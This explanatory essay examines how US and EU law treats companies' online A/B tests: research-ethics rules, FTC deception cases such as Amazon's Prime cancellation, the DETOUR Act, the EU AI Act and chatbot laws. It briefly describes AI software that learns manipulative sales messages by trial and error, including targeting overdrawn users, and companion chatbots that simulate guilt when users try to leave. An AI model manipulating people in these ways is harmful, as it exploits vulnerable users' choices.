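Since May 2025 a US regulation has required StubHub and its competitors to show the full price of live-event tickets from the start, so StubHub could not lawfully repeat its 2015 experiment with hidden fees today. Like most laws that affect A/B tests, the regulation governs what customers see. It doesn't mention experiments, and it applies whether a company shows a page to half its visitors or to all of them. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general law requiring a company to get people's consent before testing on them.

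### Why US research law misses most product tests

American universities send research on people to an ethics review board largely because of the Common Rule, a set of regulations that 16 federal departments had adopted by late 2019, according to Michelle Meyer's *There Oughta Be a Law* (2020). The rule, as set out in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), applies to research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It normally doesn't cover a startup that pays for its tests with investors' money, however risky the tests are.

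Most product tests also fall outside the rule's definition of research, a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A shop that compares two checkout pages wants to know which one sells more in that shop, and the answer may not hold elsewhere. Other parts of the rule fit A/B tests well. For example, a study involves a human subject if an investigator learns about a living person by manipulating that person's environment for research purposes, which fairly describes Facebook's emotion study.

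According to *The Upworthy Research Archive*, the news site Upworthy did not need a review board's approval to test thousands of headlines because it was not an academic institution. Cornell's review board decided that the rules did not cover the later release of the results either, because the data contained nothing about individual people and Upworthy had run the tests alone, years earlier.

A startup can come under research rules by taking a federal grant, testing a medical product that the Food and Drug Administration regulates, or working with a university. But partnerships can also be used to avoid the rules. In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, Grimmelmann (2015) uses the term "IRB laundering" for cases where a regulated institution avoids review and consent by leaving enough of the work to an unregulated one. Private contracts cover a small share of the experiments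 that the rules miss. Apple, for instance, requires apps that conduct health research to get participants' consent and an independent ethics board's approval, whoever pays for the study.

Meyer notes that the federal government considered extending the Common Rule to some privately funded clinical trials but dropped the idea in 2017. The extension would have covered only trials that measure effects on health, excluding nearly every test in an online shop.

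### Maryland's wider law

In 2002, Maryland extended the federal regulations on human research to studies without federal funding. Its statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002*, applies them to "all research using a human subject". In a letter to the governor, the Maryland Attorney General (2002) explained that the law filled a gap in the federal system but kept the federal exemptions for certain kinds of study.

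In September 2014 James Grimmelmann, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, argued that Facebook and OkCupid had broken a Maryland law by experimenting on people there without informed consent or a review board's approval. The law also lets anyone read a board's minutes, so he had asked both companies for theirs. Facebook refused and OkCupid didn't answer, which he took as an admission that they had no boards. According to CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*, the state's attorney general promised to look into the complaint, and Facebook denied that the law applied to its research. No court appears to have ruled on the argument.

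Its weak point is the definition of research, because Maryland uses the federal definition, as Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Relevant State Law Requirements* shows. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* objects that Facebook and OkCupid wanted to improve their own services, not to contribute to general knowledge. This is a good defence of most A/B tests but a poor one of the emotion study, which appeared in a scientific journal as evidence of how emotions spread between people. OkCupid's case is harder to judge, because the company wanted to know whether its match score worked, but its co-founder then drew a broader conclusion about the power of suggestion.

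Techdirt also warned that Grimmelmann's reading would outlaw ordinary headline tests and even a taste test between Coke and Pepsi. But the federal rules exempt taste tests of food that meets safety standards, and Maryland kept the exemptions. The law also doesn't cover a headline test whose only purpose is to find out which headline works on one site. Review boards can waive consent for some low-risk studies that would be impracticable without a waiver.

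Another exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions", which are brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree beforehand. If the experiment involves deception, participants must also agree in advance to be misled. OkCupid's false scores would not meet this condition, but a test on a standing panel of informed volunteers might.

Maryland's attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful research. An earlier version of the statute, in Justia's *Maryland Health*, barred the attorney general from doing so if a federal agency had already decided that an investigation was unwarranted. So the practical risk to a startup is small, but it extends to firms based outside Maryland if Grimmelmann is right about where research takes place. A startup with 20,000 users spread evenly across the US population would have about 370 in Maryland.

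A founder who plans from the start to publish a test as a finding about human behaviour should get it reviewed, which commercial boards will do for a fee. Software companies that pool results from thousands of clients should also seriously consider whether their tests need review. Each client wants to know what works in its own shop, but using the pooled results to learn which designs influence shoppers in general is much closer to producing generalizable knowledge. A company can avoid meeting the definition of research by keeping its purposes narrow and its results private, so the public has less protection from secret tests than from published ones.

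### Deceptive and unfair practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive and unfair business practices, with no exemption for small firms. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who are behaving reasonably, about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to mislead, so a shop whose software generates a false deadline can't defend itself by showing that no employee wrote it.

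A company can also deceive customers by leaving something out. Grimmelmann and his colleague Leslie Meltzer Henry told the FTC in 2014 that failing to disclose research was "an omission that a reasonable consumer would consider material", MediaPost reported. Their claim is plausible for an experiment on people's moods but not for a test of button colours, and the FTC does not appear to have brought a case on this ground alone. OkCupid's false scores and the non-working reset button alleged in New York's lawsuit against TikTok are simpler cases, because a company may not tell customers something false about the product they are using.

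Under the Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A small loss to many people can count as substantial injury. But in the earlier example, where thousands of startups adopt the same confusing cancellation page, each may take $10 from only two customers. It would be hard to show that any one startup caused substantial injury.

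The FTC also has to choose its cases. Dickinson counts 358,882 online fraud reports to the agency in 2023 and says it pursues a few dozen a year, or roughly one for every 10,000 reports. State consumer laws let customers sue, but few people will go to court over $10, and terms of service often require private arbitration and rule out group claims. A startup that misleads its users is therefore more likely to hear from an angry customer or a state attorney general than from the FTC.

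### When test results become evidence

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 sets stricter rules for online subscriptions that renew automatically. A seller must clearly disclose the terms before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging her, and give her a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC can seek fines for a first violation, which it usually can't do for an ordinary deceptive practice.

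The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that it had signed people up for its Prime subscription without their consent and made it hard to leave. Cancelling took four pages, six clicks and a choice among 15 options, in a process Amazon called Iliad. According to the complaint, Amazon had known for years that people were subscribing by accident, and had tried clearer designs but then slowed, rejected or reversed improvements because they reduced the number of subscribers.

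In September 2025, before the trial began, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the subscription law by taking billing details before disclosing the terms. Days into the trial, Amazon settled without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people. The internal records were central to the FTC's case, but because Amazon settled, no jury decided what they proved.

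An A/B test is unusually strong legal evidence because it measures how a page's wording affects customers, which lawyers would otherwise have to argue about. Suppose 6% of visitors subscribe on a vague page and 5% on a clear one. If the clear page put off nobody who understood the offer, one in six subscribers from the vague page did not mean to subscribe. With 50,000 visitors to the vague page, that is 500 people. If the company reads this result and keeps the vague page, the test is also evidence that it knew people were subscribing by mistake.

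Other research can be used in the same way. Mintz's *Instacart Agrees to Settlement in FTC Lawsuit Over Deceptive Marketing Tactics* reports that Instacart's internal research found that customers saw its "free delivery" offer as a "bait and switch" because a service fee appeared at checkout. The FTC also alleged that Instacart hid its refund option in 2022 to steer people towards credit for future orders. Instacart settled the case, which covered both practices, for $60 million.

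Startups that use AI to write and test pages may keep more of this evidence than they realise. The software can log hundreds of versions and the sales from each, even if nobody at the firm has read them. A court can penalise a company for deleting the log once the company expects a lawsuit. An honest firm also has reason to keep the log, to prove that it withdrew a misleading page as soon as someone noticed the problem.

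### The DETOUR Act

Congress has come closest to regulating company experiments directly with the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act, but no version has become law. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, introduced it in April 2019, as Ripon Advance reported. They tried again in December 2021, when a companion bill was already before the House, but the Senate version died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US SB3330* (2021). A third Senate version followed in July 2023, and AGORA's *DETOUR Act* (2023) lists it as defunct.

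The U.S. Senate bill *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2021) would have required informed consent from everyone in a "behavioral or psychological experiment", which it defined to include any study of users' observable behavior. Read literally, that definition covers a test of two shades of blue. The bill's allowances for minor changes of style, layout or text seem to apply only to its separate ban on manipulative interfaces. A company running 10,000 tests a year would have needed a review board's approval and every participant's consent for each test.

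The U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2023) was much narrower, covering only experiments with interventions designed to alter or manipulate users' emotions. Under it, Facebook's emotion study would have needed consent, but StubHub's fee test and LinkedIn's experiments with people's job contacts would not have. The wording also fits AI-driven experiments badly, since software can change users' moods without being designed to.

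For the experiments it did cover, the 2023 bill set demanding conditions:

- **Consent:** Users had to agree after reading a clear description of the research, and accepting general terms of service did not count. Neither did the consent of anyone under 17. The bill offered no alternative such as a parent's permission, so it would in effect have banned these experiments on children.
- **Disclosure:** At least every 90 days, the company had to tell participants the general purpose of the research. It also had to tell the public about any covered research meant to increase engagement or sales.
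- **Withdrawal:** Users could leave later. If the company discovered that it lacked someone's consent, it had two business days to get it or delete the data.
- **Review:** A board had to be able to approve, change or refuse each experiment. The company had to give the FTC the members' names, résumés, pay and conflicts of interest.

A board with these powers could have stopped a study like the University of Zurich's Reddit experiment, where the ethics committee could only advise. The company would still have appointed the board, though the FTC was supposed to write rules to keep it independent.

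The bill would have banned manipulative interfaces only if they impaired people's choices in order to obtain their consent or data, so a false countdown used to sell a coat would still have been legal under it. Critics nevertheless thought it went too far, and American Action Forum's *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC* argued that it "massively extends" the agency's authority.

None of this would have applied to startups, because the bill covered only services with more than 100 million authenticated users in a 30-day period. Five thousand startups with 20,000 users each could together experiment on 100 million people without the bill covering any of them.

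### Harmful manipulation under the EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

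The ban applies whether distorting behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect, and the Act's preamble adds that a company need not have intended the harm. The ban could therefore cover software that discovers a manipulative page by trial and error, although lawyers can still argue about what "purposefully" means when no person chose the technique. The requirement of significant harm is a bigger obstacle to applying the ban. A fake deadline that makes people buy a $15 shirt impairs their decision but probably doesn't harm them enough. The preamble also allows for ordinary advertising that complies with other laws.

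Article 5 separately bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. This ban also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but the technique need not be hidden or deceptive. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines give the example of using AI to target people in severe financial difficulty with advertisements for predatory financial products.

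Small firms have to obey these bans, but the maximum fine is lower for them. A large company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, including startups, the maximum is the lower of the two. A startup with €2 million in annual turnover would pay at most €140,000.

### Consent to real-world testing

The AI Act is one of the few laws that require consent to the experiment itself. The requirement covers "high-risk" systems, which include software for judging people's creditworthiness, choosing job applicants or targeting job advertisements. A company testing such a system on people in real conditions before putting it on the market must comply with Articles 60 and 61.

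Participants must agree freely after learning the test's purpose, how long it will last, what inconvenience it may cause and how to withdraw. They can leave at any time without giving a reason or being penalized, and can ask the company to delete their data. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions about them. The authorities must approve the company's testing plan, and the test can normally last up to six months, with one possible extension of up to six more.

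Meeting these conditions would have addressed much of the criticism of LinkedIn's job experiments, but the rules probably don't cover that kind of test, because recommending contacts is not the same as placing job advertisements or choosing applicants. They don't cover most A/B tests of websites either. They also apply to systems that are not yet on the market, while companies do much of their testing on products already in use.

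The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. A startup in one of these fields should therefore confirm the date in force before it plans a test. The proposed delay left the bans on manipulation in place.

### Design, data and unfair selling in Europe

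Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to use dark patterns, which are interface designs that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to choose freely. The ban applies only to services that publish their users' content, such as social networks and marketplaces. It exempts firms with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million.

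The exemption helps a startup selling to consumers less than it appears to. Article 25 does not apply where the EU's data-protection law or its directive on unfair commercial practices already applies, and neither of those exempts small firms.

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive selling. Regulators normally judge a practice by its effect on an average consumer. But if a company can foresee that the practice will particularly affect a clearly identifiable group who are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, regulators judge it by its effect on an average member of that group. The directive also lists practices that are always unlawful, including falsely stating that an offer will be available for only a very limited time in order to rush people into buying. A fake countdown timer is therefore illegal in the EU even if nobody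 can show that it harmed someone.

An A/B test usually processes personal data, even if only an account number and a record of clicks, so the company needs a legal basis for it under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to guidance from Europe's data-protection authorities, a customer's contract generally doesn't provide one, because improving a service generally isn't necessary for providing it. Many companies rely on "legitimate interests" instead, which requires them to show that they have a real interest in the test, that they need the data, and that the customer's interests don't outweigh their own.

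A test of two menus easily meets this standard, provided the privacy notice explains the purpose. Tests that use intimate information in ways customers would not expect are much harder to justify. People can object to processing on this basis, and the company must then stop if the processing is for direct marketing. A separate privacy law requires consent before a website stores or reads information on someone's device, unless doing so is strictly necessary for a service that person asked for. A cookie that only keeps a customer in the same test group may not qualify for this exception.

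Even when these laws require consent, it is consent to a use of data, not to the experiment itself.

The Commission plans to update consumer law with a Digital Fairness Act, aimed at dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so the act imposes no duties yet. Reports of what it may contain are a poor basis for designing a startup's tests.

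### Limits on companion chatbots

AI companies have prompted a few laws that apply to conversation itself. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires similar reminders for users the company knows are minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. People harmed by a violation of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000. An early draft of the bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other techniques to increase engagement, but legislators removed that part.

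Washington State's House Bill 2225 more directly addresses the behaviour that De Freitas and colleagues found when users said goodbye. From January 2027, it requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from using manipulative engagement techniques on minors, such as simulating loneliness or guilt when a young user wants to end the conversation. A startup could not lawfully let its software test such replies on children and keep whichever held their attention longest. Adults in Washington get no equivalent protection and have to rely on general consumer law, although most of the goodbye experiments were on adults.

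### A budgeting app and its users in debt

A hypothetical 15-person company has a free budgeting app with 30,000 users in the United States and 10,000 in the EU. The app reads their bank accounts, which show who is overdrawn. AI software writes messages inviting users to upgrade to a plan costing $8 or €8 a month, sends different versions to different people and keeps the versions that sell. The table shows how the main rules would probably apply.

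| What the software tries | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Two accurate messages, assigned at random | No consent needed | Privacy notice needed; consent if the test stores unnecessary data on the device |
| "Price doubles at midnight", which is false | Forbidden as deceptive | Always forbidden |
| "Members clear their debts twice as fast", without evidence | Forbidden as deceptive | Forbidden as misleading |
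| A free trial that becomes a paid plan | Clear terms, express consent and easy cancellation | Clear terms and express agreement to pay |
| An accurate message aimed at people who are overdrawn | Uncertain | Probably forbidden if it uses bank data without separate permission |

The last case is the hardest, and the software is most likely to find it. Suppose 2,000 of the European users are overdrawn. Of these, 3% upgrade after seeing an ordinary message and 6% after seeing "Worried about your balance?" The software learns to send them the second message, and 120 of them upgrade instead of 60. Everything in the message is true, and the extra 60 customers bring in €5,760 a year.

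In the United States, this would be hard to call unfair under the FTC Act, since users can see the price and decline. But a budgeting app may also count as a consumer financial service, and federal law bans "abusive" practices in that field, including taking unreasonable advantage of people's inability to protect their own interests. It is an open question whether selling an $8 subscription to someone worried about money meets that description. Much would depend on whether the plan helps people get out of debt.

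EU payments law bars a firm that reads people's bank accounts to provide an account service from using the data for other purposes. Choosing who should see a sales message is hard to present as part of the budgeting that users asked for, so the company has a problem whatever the message says. The unfair-practices directive also treats knowingly exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement as a sign of aggressive selling. An overdraft may not be that serious, but missing the rent might be, if the company sends the message the same day.

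The AI Act's ban on exploiting people's economic situation would probably not apply to the subscription, because €96 a year is unlikely to count as significant harm in most cases. If the software were selling a high-interest loan instead, the same targeting could easily be illegal. If the company tested a new AI system for deciding who qualified for the loan, that system would be high-risk, and the company would need the participants' informed consent once the rules on testing high-risk AI applied.

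The company can avoid most of these problems by keeping bank data away from the software that chooses the messages and letting that software use only claims an employee has checked. If the company also varies the price, it has to consider the surveillance-pricing laws.

Even if the company follows all this advice, it will still make many choices that no rule clearly covers. Neither system requires it to ask people whether they want to be in an ordinary test, have an independent person review the messages, or tell users afterwards what it tried on them. It is also allowed to run a test too small to detect whether overdrawn users regret upgrading. A message that is accurate, mildly worrying and sent at random is probably lawful everywhere, even if most of the extra sales come from people who can least afford the plan.

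### Whether to exempt small firms

The best reason to exempt startups is that many compliance costs don't shrink with the company. The Common Rule requires a review board to have at least five members, including one from outside the organization. Four employees would be more than a quarter of the budgeting company's staff, while Facebook's five-person review group is a negligible share of its workforce. If only large companies can afford to test, they will improve their products faster than new competitors.

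Regulators have limited resources, and one company with 100 million users is easier to supervise than thousands of small ones. Similar reasoning has kept the Common Rule from covering all private research. *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* describes a consensus that a wider rule would be cumbersome and impractical to enforce, especially since most of the studies it covered would be low-risk. Dickinson argues more generally that restricting technologies such as data analysis hampers useful products along with scams, and that governments should put more effort into enforcing existing laws.

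But a company's size has little bearing on what it can do to one customer. Koko's test involved about 4,000 people, and those who asked for help were no less vulnerable because the service was small. A cut-off based on the number of users would exempt Koko, and one based on staff would exempt a two-person company whose software runs more experiments than a large firm's employees could have managed ten years ago. Small firms are also less likely to have lawyers, reviewers or journalists watching them, so an exemption would remove outside pressure from companies with few internal checks.

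It makes more sense to exempt small firms from procedures than from prohibitions. Telling each customer the truth is no harder for a startup than for Amazon, and the FTC Act, the GDPR and the EU's unfair-practices directive rightly apply to both. But if a firm that runs twelve risky tests a year had to register a review board or publish a report every 90 days, it could spend more time on the paperwork than on the tests. The law can also adjust for size by setting lower maximum fines for small firms, as the AI Act does, without permitting them to manipulate people.

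Exemptions from consent should not depend on the number of users when experiments involve people's health, debts or emotional distress. The AI Act's testing rules depend instead on what a system is used to decide about people. A law on product experiments could similarly require consent whenever a test puts something serious at stake for the person in it, while letting companies of any size test minor changes, such as the colour of a button, without consent.
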